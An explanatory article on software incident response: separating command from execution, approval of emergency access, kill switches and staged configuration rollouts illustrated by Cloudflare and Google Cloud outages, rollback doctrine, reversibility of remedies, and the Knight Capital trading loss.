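Google adds a planning role to track how far the system has departed from its normal state, so that the team can reverse temporary changes after the incident.

Only the operations team should modify the system during an incident, according to Google. Google illustrates the reason with a fictional outage in which Malcolm, an engineer outside the response, hears about the trouble from a colleague and deploys a change he is certain will help. The servers restart and then crash. Firefighters call people like Malcolm *freelancers*, and the commander has the authority to stop them.

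Google presents this as a rule of conduct, and Malcolm's credentials evidently still worked. A company could enforce the rule by granting emergency privileges only to people the commander has assigned to operations. It would then need a quick way to add someone, or the access system would delay a specialist who was urgently needed.

### A destructive command, from proposal to report

The following exchange is invented. An online shop's standby database, db2, has stopped copying from the live database, db1, and the copying program displays no message. The shop is still taking orders.

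An engineer says she intends to delete the database directory on db2 because she thinks files from a failed attempt are blocking the copy. She expects copying to start within a minute. Other people can now check the machine, the action, the reason and the expected result.

The commander asks how risky this is, a question from PagerDuty's script, and whether they could undo it. The engineer replies that db2 holds nothing that db1 lacks. But if the command ran on db1 by mistake, the shop would lose every order since last night's backup. The commander then asks what else could make the program go quiet. This question gives the team its best chance of noticing that the engineer is fixated on one theory, because she has to compare it with another in front of people who are not attached to hers. A database specialist says the program sometimes waits several minutes for the live server. Nobody present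 at GitLab knew this, so the question alone might not have been enough there.

The commander decides to wait five minutes and then go ahead with the deletion if nothing has changed, and he asks whether anyone has strong objections. PagerDuty prefers this wording to "Does everyone agree?", which makes some people talk over each other while quieter ones stay silent. But a specialist who only half remembers how a program behaves might not consider their doubt a strong objection. Before a deletion, the commander should probably ask for small doubts too.

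PagerDuty also advises commanders that a wrong decision is better than no decision. This is reasonable advice for restarting a server, since the team can try something else if that fails, but poor advice for deleting data.

Five minutes later, the copy still hasn't started. The commander assigns the deletion to the engineer by name, gives her three minutes and waits for her to acknowledge the task. She types the command and, before running it, reads out the name of the machine on her screen, db1. A second engineer, who is watching her shared screen, notices that this isn't the machine she named at the start and tells her to stop. The commander isn't looking at the screen and would have missed the mistake if the engineer hadn't read the name aloud. PagerDuty's script requires the engineer to acknowledge the task but not to read out the target, so a team should add that step for destructive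 commands.

The engineer connects to db2, runs the command and reports the machine, the result and the time, and the scribe records them. The commander asks someone else to confirm that copying has begun and that customers can still place orders. If the command had run on the wrong machine, the engineer's report would show it too late to prevent the damage, as at GitLab.

Apart from the five-minute wait, the discussion takes about two minutes. In an outage costing $10,000 a minute, those two minutes would cost $20,000, which is worth paying if the discussion reduces the chance of a $5 million error by more than 0.4 percentage points.

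### Who should approve an emergency bypass

Suppose the engineer also needs break-glass access to run her command. Google allows the commander to remove roadblocks for the operations team but does not specify whether guardrails count as roadblocks. PagerDuty makes the commander's decisions final but does not mention emergency access. A company therefore has to decide for itself who approves the access. The delays below are invented.

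| Who approves | Delay | Cost at $10,000 a minute | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer alone | None | None | None |
| The commander | 1 minute | $10,000 | Does not do the repair, but is under the same pressure to end the outage |
| A second engineer | 3 minutes | $30,000 | Can judge the command, but may believe the same theory |
| A manager outside the incident | 15 minutes | $150,000 | Under less pressure, but relies on what the responders say |

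With the HEART multipliers, a colleague's check reduced the expected damage from a possible $5 million error by $180,000 in the afternoon and $432,000 at three in the morning. If waiting costs $10,000 a minute, the check would be worth a wait of up to 18 minutes in the afternoon and 43 at night. The manager's approval would then also be worth waiting for if it were as good as a colleague's check, but it probably isn't, because a manager woken at three in the morning is as tired as everyone else and knows less about the fault.

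The commander is well placed to judge whether the team needs a bypass, since he knows which repairs are under way and what they might interfere with. But PagerDuty doesn't require commanders to have deep technical knowledge, so he may not notice a fault in the command itself. A second engineer can notice it, although she may know little about the rest of the response. The American nuclear rule requires approval from a licensed senior operator, who should be able to judge both whether the bypass is needed and whether the command is sound.

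An outside manager is most useful when it's unclear whether there is an emergency. Great Circle's *When declaring an incident becomes everyone’s favorite workaround* describes people declaring incidents because the normal process is too slow, and recommends light approval from a designated release manager instead. At Salesforce, such a manager could have asked what was broken before the DNS change went out.

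When several incidents compete, someone outside the response may also have to decide. Great Circle's *Area Command* (2026) describes a temporary coordinator above the incidents' commanders. The coordinator may accept a worse outcome in one incident to get a better one in another. The organisation in the paper used this arrangement about twice a year, typically for an hour. If one team's bypass would take servers that another team needs for its repair, neither team's commander should approve it alone.

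Managers can also interfere without taking responsibility. If an executive joins the call and orders a rollback, PagerDuty tells the commander to ask, "Do you wish to take command?" The executive must then either become the commander or stop interrupting.

Most companies would probably do best to have the commander decide whether to use the bypass and a second engineer check the exact command. Based on the table, these steps would take four minutes if done one after the other. If nobody else answers, the engineer should be allowed to make a reversible repair alone, but not to delete the only current copy of the data.

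### Whether the roles improve outcomes

Google reports that managed incidents end sooner, and in the earlier chapter it credits its approach with reducing average recovery time, but it gives no figures for either claim. Comparing the length of incidents with and without a commander could mislead, because companies call in commanders for their worst outages. Those outages might still last longer on average than other incidents, even if commanders shorten every one of them.

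One of Google's own outages gives mixed support for a formal command structure. For 6 hours and 40 minutes, customers in Europe could not create new clusters on its Kubernetes service, which runs groups of machines for them. The first responders investigated separately, with no formal structure until more than two hours after the first alert. The new communications lead then called for experts, one of whom noticed the failing component, and the team had a plausible cause by 9:56 am. Better organisation seems to have helped with the diagnosis, but the outage lasted until 12:11 pm. Google concluded that it could have ended the harm by 10 am if it had had a tool for returning all the software images to a known good state.

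The evidence from fire services is also limited. Chase cites an estimate that the Californian design could save more than 15 per cent of firefighting costs and fire losses, but Stanford Research Institute made that estimate in 1974, before anyone had used the system. A report published by Business of Government credits this style of organisation with "remarkable success" over three decades "when used appropriately". That qualification makes the claim hard to test, because supporters can blame any failure on inappropriate use.

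Aviation has studied teamwork for longer. In December 1978, a United Airlines crew circled near Portland, Oregon, while the captain dealt with a landing gear problem, until the aircraft ran out of fuel. Ten people died. The other crew members had mentioned the fuel but had not made the danger clear to him. Airlines responded to such accidents with *crew resource management*, training that teaches captains to invite challenges and junior crew to make them. *Team Training in the Skies* (Salas, Burke and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 58 published accounts of this training and found that it generally improved what crews learned and how they behaved, but could not establish whether it made flying safer.

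Studies of resuscitation teams offer more direct evidence on separating deciding from executing. Cooper and Wakelam (1999), in *Leadership of Resuscitation Teams*, observed 20 resuscitation attempts and found that teams performed less effectively when the leader joined in the physical work. Joining in may not have caused the poorer performance, since a leader may step in because the team is already struggling. Hunziker and colleagues (2010), in *Brief Leadership Instructions Improve Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation in a High-Fidelity Simulation*, ran a randomised trial in which medical students received short instructions on either leadership or technique. Four months later, the leadership group started resuscitation sooner than the technique group.

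These findings support teaching software responders to speak up and to lead, but they are weaker support for having a separate commander. A resuscitation team stands around one patient and follows a standard procedure, while software responders often work remotely on a fault that nobody has seen before. No comparable trial seems to have tested whether a commander reduces destructive errors in software incidents.

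### When the commander becomes the bottleneck

Laura Maguire, whose case studies examined the extra work of coordination, is also the best-known critic of the single commander. In a 2019 article for ACM Queue, she described an outage in which responders proposed eight theories and discarded five in under seven minutes. Within ten minutes, ten responders were working on the problem. A commander has to follow the technical details well enough to anticipate what comes next while also directing everyone's work. Maguire argued that more attention to one task leaves less for the other, and that in a fast, unfamiliar incident the commander falls behind and slows everyone down. She accepted that the role can suit slower or more predictable incidents involving few people.

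Calling for help adds to responders' workload, because someone has to arrange access for each newcomer and explain what has happened so far. Responders who are too busy for these interruptions often move to a private chat. In her dissertation, Maguire calls this the Allspaw-Collins effect, after the engineers who first noticed it (Surfing Complexity, *The Allspaw-Collins effect*, 2023). She considers private chats a sensible adaptation, though reviewers tend to treat them as a breach of discipline.

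Two engineers in a private chat can also agree on a destructive command without anyone else knowing. Maguire recommends supporting subgroups and keeping the main response informed of their progress, and the published guides already allow something similar. PagerDuty lets a commander create a sub-team with its own leader, chat room and deadline, and Google had up to four task forces working at once during the cluster outage. A company could let engineers diagnose a fault wherever they like but require them to announce every change to production in the main channel. This would keep the check on dangerous commands without sending every message through the commander.

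Maguire's cases are good evidence that responders work around commanders, but weaker evidence of how much commanders slow a response, because nobody ran the same incidents without one. In *How Many Is Too Much?*, slides for a conference talk, Maguire called for keeping incident command as "A role, not THE role" rather than abolishing it, with responders changing how they coordinate as the incident develops. In *An Organizational Response to Incidents*, Maguire (2023) pointed out that most participants follow rather than command, so training them could improve a response more than concentrating on the commander.

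Small teams also object that they don't have enough people to fill separate roles. The usual reply is to combine roles. Anx (2021) showed in slides how a team could divide them between a primary and a backup on-call engineer, and Google's incident commander keeps every role that nobody else has taken. But if one engineer holds all the roles, that engineer both decides and executes, and the team loses its main protection against acting on the wrong target.

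A team of two can keep that protection if one person approves and records commands while the other types them. An engineer working alone can at least write down the intended machine and the expected result before running a destructive command, then compare them with the screen. This can help her notice a wrong target, but it is unlikely to help her notice a wrong diagnosis, because she wrote the note while she believed that diagnosis.

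## Kill switches and other changes that reach everything at once

Reading out a machine's name before running a command protects against acting on the wrong machine, but it doesn't help with a change that reaches every machine at once, as most kill switches do.

Suppose the online shop's new discount feature starts to crash the checkout. Each copy of the checkout program reads a stored setting, called a *flag*, before it works out a discount. An engineer changes the flag to "off" in one place, and a distribution channel copies the change to several thousand machines. The program then skips the discount calculation and charges the full price. Nobody has to build or release a corrected program, so the repair takes seconds instead of most of an hour.

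*Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, by Walcer, Guliani and colleagues, describes Google's broader idea of a "Big Red Button", a simple, easily triggered action that reverts or shuts down whatever is causing the trouble. It advises engineers to identify their button before they make a risky change. One Google engineer narrowly avoided a major outage by unplugging a desktop computer before a change sent from it could spread.

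A kill switch is useful because it takes effect quickly and everywhere, which a gradual rollout avoids for safety. But using the switch is also a change to production. Turning a feature off can cause failures, even though it feels safer than turning one on, because the program may never have run without that feature. For example, if a switch turns off the discount code and a later step needs its result, the switch could break orders that had nothing wrong with them.

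### Cloudflare switches off a testing tool

In the first week of December 2025, a critical vulnerability became public in React Server Components, part of a popular framework for building websites. Cloudflare's firewall protects customers' sites by holding the body of each request in memory and checking it for malicious content. The firewall held up to 128 kilobytes, but applications built with Next.js, a framework based on React, accept 1 megabyte by default. Malicious content could therefore sit beyond the part the firewall checked, so Cloudflare's engineers began raising the limit to 1 megabyte.

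Cloudflare released the higher limit gradually. During the rollout, the company noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules didn't support the larger size (Cloudflare, 2025). Nobody needed the tool at the time and it didn't affect customers' traffic, so the company turned it off. It made this change through its global configuration system, which has no gradual rollout and reaches every server within seconds.

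The change went out at 08:47 UTC on 5 December and reached the whole network by 08:48. Automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident at 08:50. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and all traffic was back to normal a minute later. For those 25 minutes, almost every request to an affected site returned an error. The affected customers all used Cloudflare's managed firewall rules and the older of its two proxies, the programs that receive and forward web requests. They accounted for about 28 per cent of the HTTP (web) traffic that Cloudflare serves.

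Each rule in Cloudflare's firewall has a filter, which selects requests, and an action, such as "block" or "log". The action "execute" runs another set of rules. Cloudflare used a rule of this type to run its test rules, and the engineers applied the kill switch to it. They followed the standard procedure, which had helped in several earlier incidents, but nobody had ever applied the switch to an "execute" rule.

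The switch worked, and the proxy skipped the rule without running the test rules behind it. The proxy then ran the code that collects the results. For any rule labelled "execute", this code read from an object attached to the rule to find where the results were in a list, then copied them. Because the proxy had skipped the rule, the object did not exist, but the rule was still labelled "execute". The code failed when it tried to read from the missing object, and the proxy returned an error to the visitor. A one-line check that the object existed would have prevented the outage.

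The mistake had been in the code for many years. Cloudflare pointed out that languages with strong type systems prevent it, and that its newer proxy, written in Rust, did not fail. This is a good reason to finish replacing the old proxy, but Rust does not prevent every failure, since a Rust program crashed in Cloudflare's November outage.

### The urgent change was the slow one

The engineers released the higher limit gradually, even though it protected customers from attackers and speed mattered. They turned the testing tool off everywhere within a minute. As with Salesforce's DNS change, no service was down, and the tool could apparently have stayed on for hours, so acting that quickly had no benefit.

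Cloudflare wrote in its later recovery plan, *Code Orange* (2025), that it turned the tool off because it needed to get ahead of attackers. That explains why the engineers were in a hurry, but the tool was not protecting customers from attackers. Turning it off would have been urgent only if the rollout could not continue while the tool was running, and Cloudflare has not said whether it could.

Cloudflare reversed the change 21 minutes after declaring the incident, although it says it identified the problem shortly after the change. According to Cloudflare, in both of its late-2025 outages security controls kept staff from tools they needed, and some internal systems were down because they depended on the failed network. Getting access therefore probably took a good part of the 21 minutes. The reversal then spread in about a minute, through the same fast channel that had spread the fault.

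Computer Weekly reported that after the November outage, Cloudflare promised to add more global kill switches for its features. This was sensible, because turning off bot detection might have shortened that outage. But every new switch adds a state that the software has to work in but that ordinary traffic never tests. Cloudflare had also promised to roll out configuration changes in stages, but was still building the system for this when it turned off the testing tool.

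### Google Cloud's red button

Google used a kill switch to remedy the Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025. Ventrata, a customer, reprinted Google's full incident report on its status page in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

A program called Service Control checks that each request to a Google Cloud service is authorised and within the customer's quota, or permitted amount of use. On 29 May, Google added code for extra quota checks and released it region by region. No problem appeared during the rollout because the new code would run only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one.

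At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with blank fields entered the database and spread to every region within seconds. The new code could not handle a blank field, so Service Control repeatedly crashed and restarted worldwide, and customers' requests failed.

The code had a red button. The table combines the full report with the shorter account that Google (2025) posted on its status page the day after the outage.

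| Time from the start | Progress |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Engineers are assessing the incident |
| 10 minutes | They know the cause and are preparing the red button |
| About 25 minutes | The red button is ready |
| 40 minutes | It has reached every region, and the smaller ones are starting to recover |
| About 2 hours | Every region except us-central1 has recovered |
| 2 hours 40 minutes to 3 hours | The us-central1 region recovers |

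The fix took 40 minutes, although the bad data had spread in seconds. Google hasn't explained why the button took 15 minutes to prepare, or whether its engineers deliberately rolled it out gradually over the next 15. Most of the outage came after the rollout. In the larger regions, many copies of Service Control restarted at once and overloaded the database they all read from.

Programmers normally prevent such a crowd with *randomised exponential backoff*, in which each copy waits a random time before trying again and waits longer after every failure. Suppose 6,000 copies restart at once and the database can answer 500 requests a second. If every copy sends a request in the same second, most requests fail, and most fail again if the copies all retry together. If each copy first waits a random time of up to a minute, the database gets about 100 requests a second and can answer them all. Service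 Control had no such delay, so Google's engineers had to limit the restarts themselves and send some traffic to other databases.

Congdon (2025), in *When Red Buttons Arent Enough*, suspects that the team relied on the red button instead of a feature flag, which at Google turns new code on gradually, starting with internal projects. He doubts that this code was too difficult to put behind a flag, since the button could already turn it off. He calls kill switches necessary but not sufficient. The outage supports this, because a kill switch can shorten a failure, but only after the failure has reached everybody.

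Google also claimed that a feature flag would have exposed the fault in testing, which is less certain. The crash required both the new code and a policy with blank fields. If Google had turned the flag on in every region by 12 June without testing such a policy, the same outage would have happened. Google promised to roll out this kind of data in stages, with time to detect problems. Congdon considers this the most important of Google's fixes, and it would have helped whether or not the code had a flag.

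### What makes a kill switch dependable

The Cloudflare outage is a strong argument for testing a kill switch on everything it can turn off, because the switch's earlier successes were evidence only about the kinds of rule engineers had already tried. Cloudflare names four kinds of action and has two proxies, so there are eight combinations to test. For each one, a team could apply the switch on a few servers and send requests through every step, including those after the disabled rule.

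During a 15-minute global YouTube outage in 2016, according to Walcer and colleagues, engineers tried to relieve the system with a risky load-shedding process, which cuts the amount of work the servers accept. It set off a cascade of further failures. Google's *Emergency Response* describes another outage that lasted longer because untested rollback procedures turned out to be flawed.

A switch must also be independent of whatever it has to repair. If bad data makes a program crash at startup, the program has to read the flag before that data, or it will crash before the flag can turn the feature off. The people using the switch also need communication tools that don't depend on the broken system. When a 2017 fault logged millions of people out of their Google accounts, the company's own teams had been expecting to coordinate the repair over Google Hangouts and Google Meet. Cloudflare's kill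 switch gets its instructions through the global configuration system, which was working in December. If that system failed, the kill switch would probably fail too.

How much a kill switch turns off also matters. Google's red button turned off one code path. If the only switch had turned off all of Service Control, the engineers would have had to choose between refusing every request and accepting requests without checking who had sent them. Google now intends Service Control to *fail open*, meaning it will let requests through when a check breaks. This is a good choice for quotas, since the worst result is that some customers exceed their limits for an hour, but it would be a bad one for authorisation, because strangers might get at customers' data.

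The choice is harder when the broken component is a safety control. On 27 February 2026, a configuration change disrupted the filtering service that supports all of Google's Gemini models, and customers got errors for 1 hour and 58 minutes, according to Google Cloud (2026). Engineers rolled the change back and added capacity. A switch that skipped the filter might have restored the models sooner, but users would have received unfiltered answers. A kill switch on a guardrail is also an emergency bypass, so it needs the same alarm and later review as break-glass access.

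Finally, engineers need to be able to undo the switch, as Cloudflare's did in about a minute, but changing a flag back doesn't necessarily undo its effects. If the shop turns payments off for half an hour, thousands of customers may try to pay as soon as payments resume, and the shop needs a way to let them in gradually.

### Whether to stage an emergency change

A separate emergency channel can keep working when the normal one fails, but engineers rarely use it, so its faults go unnoticed.

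*Design for Recovery*, by Joyner, McCune and colleagues, recommends building one release system that can go as fast as anyone might ever need, then limiting its speed by policy. An emergency release then uses the normal system "turned up to maximum", so every routine release also tests the emergency one. Engineers can also change the speed partway through a release. If they are slowly releasing a security patch and learn that attackers have started to exploit the flaw, they can raise the limit.

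Cloudflare had required new software to pass several stages, beginning with employees' own traffic, but it normally sent configuration changes everywhere at once. Teams could release one gradually, but only with considerable extra work.

Even a very short first stage would have greatly reduced the damage in December. Losing 28 per cent of traffic for 25 minutes is equivalent to losing all of it for 7 minutes. If the change had first gone to 1 per cent of the servers and engineers had withdrawn it after five minutes, the damage would have been equivalent to less than one second of a full outage, assuming the older proxy was as common on those servers as on the rest.

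There is much less reason to stage a fix when everything is already down. By the time Google's red button was ready, Service Control was crashing in every region, so even a faulty button could have done little further damage, while waiting prolonged the outage. Walcer and colleagues advise matching the risk of a repair to the severity of the outage, and accept that engineers may bypass standard procedures if everything is broken. Pacing the restarts would still have helped in us-central1.

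The staged emergency path that would have suited Salesforce therefore needs one exception. A change, including a kill switch, can skip the first stage if the person releasing it declares that the affected service is already down. The release system can check this against its own error-rate data, which is easier than judging whether a deadline is urgent. The engineers who turned off Cloudflare's testing tool could not truthfully have declared that the affected service was already down.

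Gergely argues in *Cloudflare's latest outage proves dangers of global configuration changes (again)* that staging takes a lot of work to build and slows down every release, so it makes little sense for small companies that need to change their products quickly. That seems right for a company with five servers. His example of a large company is Datadog, which sells monitoring software. Running on three cloud providers gave Datadog little protection in 2023, when all its machines installed an operating system update within the same period. The resulting outage cost $5 million.

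### Snapstone and the race against attackers

In 2026 Cloudflare finished Snapstone, its tool for staging configuration changes and rolling back faulty ones automatically. Teams choose what to bundle into a package for Snapstone to release. It can be a data file, like the one behind the November outage, or a single control flag, like the one engineers changed in December. A kill switch like the one in December can therefore now go through the same checks as new software.

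Attackers can benefit from the delay of a staged rollout. Cloudflare built Quicksilver, the software behind its global configuration system, to get a new setting to 90 per cent of its servers within seconds, and used that speed to block new threats. Suppose instead that a new defence goes to 1 per cent of traffic immediately, 10 per cent after ten minutes, 50 per cent after twenty and all of it after thirty. A site then waits about 24 minutes for protection on average. That hardly matters for a vulnerability that customers will take weeks to patch, but a site already under attack could be unprotected for most of the attack.

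The order of the stages could make this worse. Cloudflare normally releases software to its free customers first and moves more slowly with the most critical parts of its network. This is the right order when the main danger is a faulty release, but during an attack the customers with the most to lose would get the new defence last.

Automatic rollback could also remove a defence during an attack. A new firewall rule is supposed to refuse requests, and an attack raises error rates by itself, so a health check that only counts failed requests might trigger a rollback in either case, as if the release were bad. Each service's team chooses its own measures of success and can allow for this, but it has to do so before the attack.

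Cloudflare has judged that near-instant changes are useful in many cases but "rarely necessary". In December, it chose to release its protection against the React vulnerability in stages while attackers were trying to exploit it, which supports that judgment. Staged releases can also be frequent. In one week in 2026, Cloudflare started more than 50 for a single system, many overlapping. Overlapping releases keep changes from queuing behind one another, though each still takes as long as its stages require.

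Cloudflare has published neither the length of the stages nor the number of faulty changes that Snapstone has stopped, so it is hard to say how much protection it has given up. Cloudflare says internal configuration changes no longer reach the network instantly "in most cases", but it has not named the exceptions. The most likely ones are urgent defences against an attack in progress. If those still go everywhere at once, Cloudflare needs to practise releasing and withdrawing them on every version of its proxy, because there is no early stage in which to catch a mistake.

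## Rolling back first, and which remedies can be undone

When a health check fails, Cloudflare's Snapstone returns the network to its earlier configuration without working out what was wrong with the new one. Many reliability engineers think people should also restore the last known good state first and look for the cause afterwards. The usual method is *rollback*, which means returning software, configuration or data to an earlier version.

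Hilton (2017) writes in *Reliable releases and rollbacks* that "rollbacks are normal" at Google. A team rolls back a new release as soon as it finds or reasonably suspects an error, and nobody treats this as an attack on the code's author. Other teams prefer to *roll forward*, which means releasing a quick fix. The engineer Jos Visser worked in such a team when a release he was running raised the site's error rate. The fix wasn't obvious and the developers who knew the code were asleep nine time zones away, so he put back the last good version, which outraged his colleagues.

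Hilton objects to rolling forward because it makes people write code under severe pressure. He says Google has often seen a hurried fix fail or make things worse. Even a fix that works leaves production running a version that skipped the usual testing.

### Three premises

The argument for rolling back first is that most outages follow a change, the old state worked, and responders can return to it without diagnosing the fault.

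The best figures on the first premise are in Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, which samples thousands of postmortems from 2010 to 2017. New software versions triggered 37 per cent of outages, configuration changes 31 per cent and hardware only 2 per cent. The eight listed triggers add up to exactly 100 per cent, so the list may omit rarer ones, which would make the true shares slightly smaller. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) cites industry reports that changes are still the most common type of trigger across cloud providers.

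For data centre operators, by contrast, power failures remain the leading cause of serious outages, APMdigest reports, and IT and networking problems accounted for 23 per cent in 2024. The Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis 2026* (2026) adds that major fires have gradually become more frequent. A rollback can't help with a power cut or a fire. The figures probably differ because a company like Google can run a service from several data centres, so its users may never notice the loss of one.

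Even if a change caused the incident, responders have to find the right one. *Learning from Change* (2026) examined 175,000 changes that a regulated company made in a year, about 20 an hour on average. Only about 2.4 per cent triggered a serious incident. The faulty change may also be an old one. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) describes a study by He and colleagues of 256 incidents, in which 37.87 per cent of the faulty changes had made the system less able to tolerate a later fault. Undoing the latest change would not remove that weakness.

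The second premise, that the old state worked, is true only for the data, traffic and neighbouring programs it ran with at the time. An earlier version of a checkout program may fail if the payment company has since withdrawn the interface it used. Hilton advises teams to assume that any service they depend on might be rolled back by one version. A team that needs version 8 of another service should therefore wait until version 9 is running.

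Responders can roll back without knowing which line of code is wrong, but they need some reason to suspect a particular release. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that code bugs caused 21.5 per cent of serious incidents at Microsoft, but code changes made up only 7.6 per cent of the fixes. Engineers often stopped the harm another way and left the bug for later.

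According to Chen and colleagues, on-call engineers prioritize quick steps such as rollback because they work to tight deadlines. It is less clear how often a rollback is enough to end an outage. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) collects 950 public incident reports, 832 of which state how the company ended the harm, so somebody could count how many of those incidents ended with a rollback.

Rolling back first can be worthwhile even if it usually fails. Suppose a rollback takes 5 minutes, while finding and repairing the cause takes 60. If the rollback works 15 per cent of the time, trying it first reduces the average outage from 60 minutes to about 56. Trying it first shortens the average outage as long as it works more than about 8 per cent of the time. This assumes that a failed rollback does no harm, but rolling back a security patch, for example, reopens the vulnerability it fixed.

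### What to prepare before an outage

Rollback is one of several *generic mitigations*, actions that reduce the harm from many kinds of outage before anyone fully understands the cause. Google engineer Jennifer Mace described the main ones in an article for O'Reilly.

| Mitigation | What it does | Preparation | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Returns a program or configuration to an earlier version | A stored old version and a recent practice run | Something else has changed since |
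| Data rollback | Restores earlier data | Dated copies that staff have practised restoring | The newer data is too valuable to lose |
| Draining traffic | Sends requests to another region | Spare capacity there, and users who aren't tied to one region | The other region has the same fault |
| Adding capacity | Runs more copies of a program | Spare machines, and a database that can serve them | The shortage is somewhere else |
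| Isolating a region, machine or user | Keeps a fault away from everyone else | Parts that can run separately | The fault has already spread |
| Degrading the service | Does less work for each request | A reduced mode, already tested | Users need every function |
| Blocking | Refuses requests from a harmful source | A way to recognise them | They look like ordinary requests |

Draining traffic from a region works only if the remaining regions have enough spare capacity, which a company has to buy long before the outage. If the company runs in two regions, each using 60 per cent of its capacity, emptying one would push the other to 120 per cent. With three regions at 60 per cent, emptying one would push the other two to 90 per cent each.

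Draining also works less well when a fault affects other regions or will soon reach them. Dubie, reviewing recent outages for Network World, contrasts two at Microsoft's Azure Front Door. Software defects crashed sites serving Europe, the Middle East and Africa on 9 October, while a configuration change affected users worldwide on 29 October. During the second outage, there would have been no healthy region to send people to. Mace warns that if a faulty release is still spreading, an engineer who drains the first region to show errors may see them again half an hour later, when the next region gets the release.

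Mitigations that nobody uses tend to stop working. Hilton recommends rolling back every few weeks even when nothing is wrong, because it is better to find a broken rollback while the new release is healthy.

Some systems return to the old state automatically. Cloudflare's software now rejects a new configuration it can't read and continues with the previous one. At Meta, every code and configuration change passes through an automatic health check, which can compare updated machines with others that still run the old version. If the check fails, most release systems undo only the change that was rolling out. These checks have to be accurate, because false alarms delay good releases and lead engineers to ignore later ones. KL and colleagues report that Meta reduced the share of false alarms from 12.1 to 2.7 per cent in one year.

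### When an action is reversible

An action is *reversible* if the team has decided what the relevant state includes and someone has tested a way to restore it within a stated time and at a stated loss. For example, "we can send customers back to the first region within five minutes, and a few hundred will have to sign in again" is more useful than "we can undo it".

Reversibility is separate from the harm an action does. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a method for judging the risks that AI agents take, scores the two separately. Permanently deleting unimportant temporary files is irreversible but nearly harmless. Sending all customer traffic to a region without the capacity for it is easy to undo but very harmful while it lasts.

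The following ranking runs roughly from the easiest remedy to undo to the hardest.

| Remedy | How to undo it | What may be lost anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Code rollback, with data formats unchanged | Release the newer version again | Use of the new features for a while |
| Traffic shift | Send the traffic back | Sessions and unfinished requests |
| Restart | Nothing restores the old memory | Unfinished work and evidence of the fault |
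| Schema change | Change the structure back, and restore any data it removed | Records written since the backup |
| Failover with lost writes | Merge two databases by hand | Orders that nobody can reconcile |
| Permanent deletion | Restore a backup, if there is one | Everything since that backup |
| Messages or payments already sent | Send a correction or a refund | The recipient has already read or acted on it |

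The order can change with the circumstances. Restarting a program that keeps nothing in memory is safer than most traffic shifts, and deletion is easy to reverse while the provider still has the deleted data.

A restart can't be fully undone, even though the program is running again a minute later. It erases anything the program held only in memory, including half-finished payments and perhaps the only evidence of what went wrong. If the program kept thousands of frequently used records in memory to reduce the load on the database, it has to fetch them all again, and the database may not keep up. Something similar happened to Google's database when many copies of Service Control restarted together.

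A *failover* makes a standby system take over from the live one. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) describes this as generally low-risk for front-end programs that store no data of their own. Databases are more difficult. Suppose a shop's standby database is 30 seconds behind the live one, and customers place 20 orders a second. At the moment of failover, the standby lacks 600 orders. Ten minutes later, it has accepted 12,000 new ones that the old database lacks. If the engineer switches straight back, the shop recovers the 600 and loses the 12,000. Switching back in the first few seconds would have lost far fewer orders, but the loss grows with each new order the standby accepts.

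A *schema* is the structure of a database, such as its tables and columns. Changing it can block a later code rollback, because the old program has never run with the new structure. Hilton recommends that the team first release a version that adds no features but can handle both structures, then change the schema, and only then release the version with the new features. If the last release fails, the team can return to the intermediate version without changing the database.

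### Knight Capital rolls back the wrong servers

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that accounted for about 10 per cent of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of a faulty software release, and a rollback made the fault worse. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated and described what happened in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

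A Knight system called SMARS split customers' large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to the market. It still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight moved that counter in 2005 and never retested Power Peg, which would now keep sending child orders after the parent order was complete.

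In July 2012 Knight added code to SMARS for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Technicians installed it in stages on seven of the eight servers. One technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked his work.

On 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth server the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into 4 million trades covering more than 397 million shares. Knight eventually lost about $10 million for each of those minutes.

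Knight's technology team searched for the fault while the system went on trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Orders kept arriving with the flag set, and those servers began to run Power Peg too. The SEC order does not specify when this happened or how much of the loss resulted from it.

The trouble had followed a change, as the first premise predicts, but the second premise did not hold. The old code had been harmless because nothing activated it, and now customers' orders did. To restore the previous week's state, Knight would also have had to refuse those orders or clear their flags. A rollback can fail this way whenever it reverts only part of a system.

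Responders also needed to diagnose more of the problem than the doctrine suggests. The faulty server was the one that had *not* changed, so installing the new code there or turning that server off would have been a sound repair. Comparing the software on all eight servers would have shown the difference, though this is much easier to see in hindsight. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent 97 emails with the words "Power Peg disabled". Staff did not normally review such messages, and nobody acted on them.

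Trying the rollback on one server first might have limited the damage. But Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, so the team might not have noticed that the trial had gone wrong. Disconnecting SMARS from the market would have been safer because it would have stopped the losses from growing, whichever server was at fault. Knight could have reconnected later, missing some business in the meantime. The SEC faulted Knight for giving its staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, and Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013).

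### Low-risk and high-risk remedies

Researchers who want software to choose repairs have tried to write these distinctions down. Bilal and colleagues divide the permitted mitigations M into two sets:

M = M_low ∪ M_high

M_low holds actions with a well-tested way back. M_high holds those that change what other parts of the system rely on or that have lasting side effects, such as schema changes and broad changes of policy. Each organisation has to draw its own line between the two. The system then picks an action a* by this rule:

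a* = the a in M that minimises Impact(a) + λ × Risk(a), provided that g(a, E, Π) = 1

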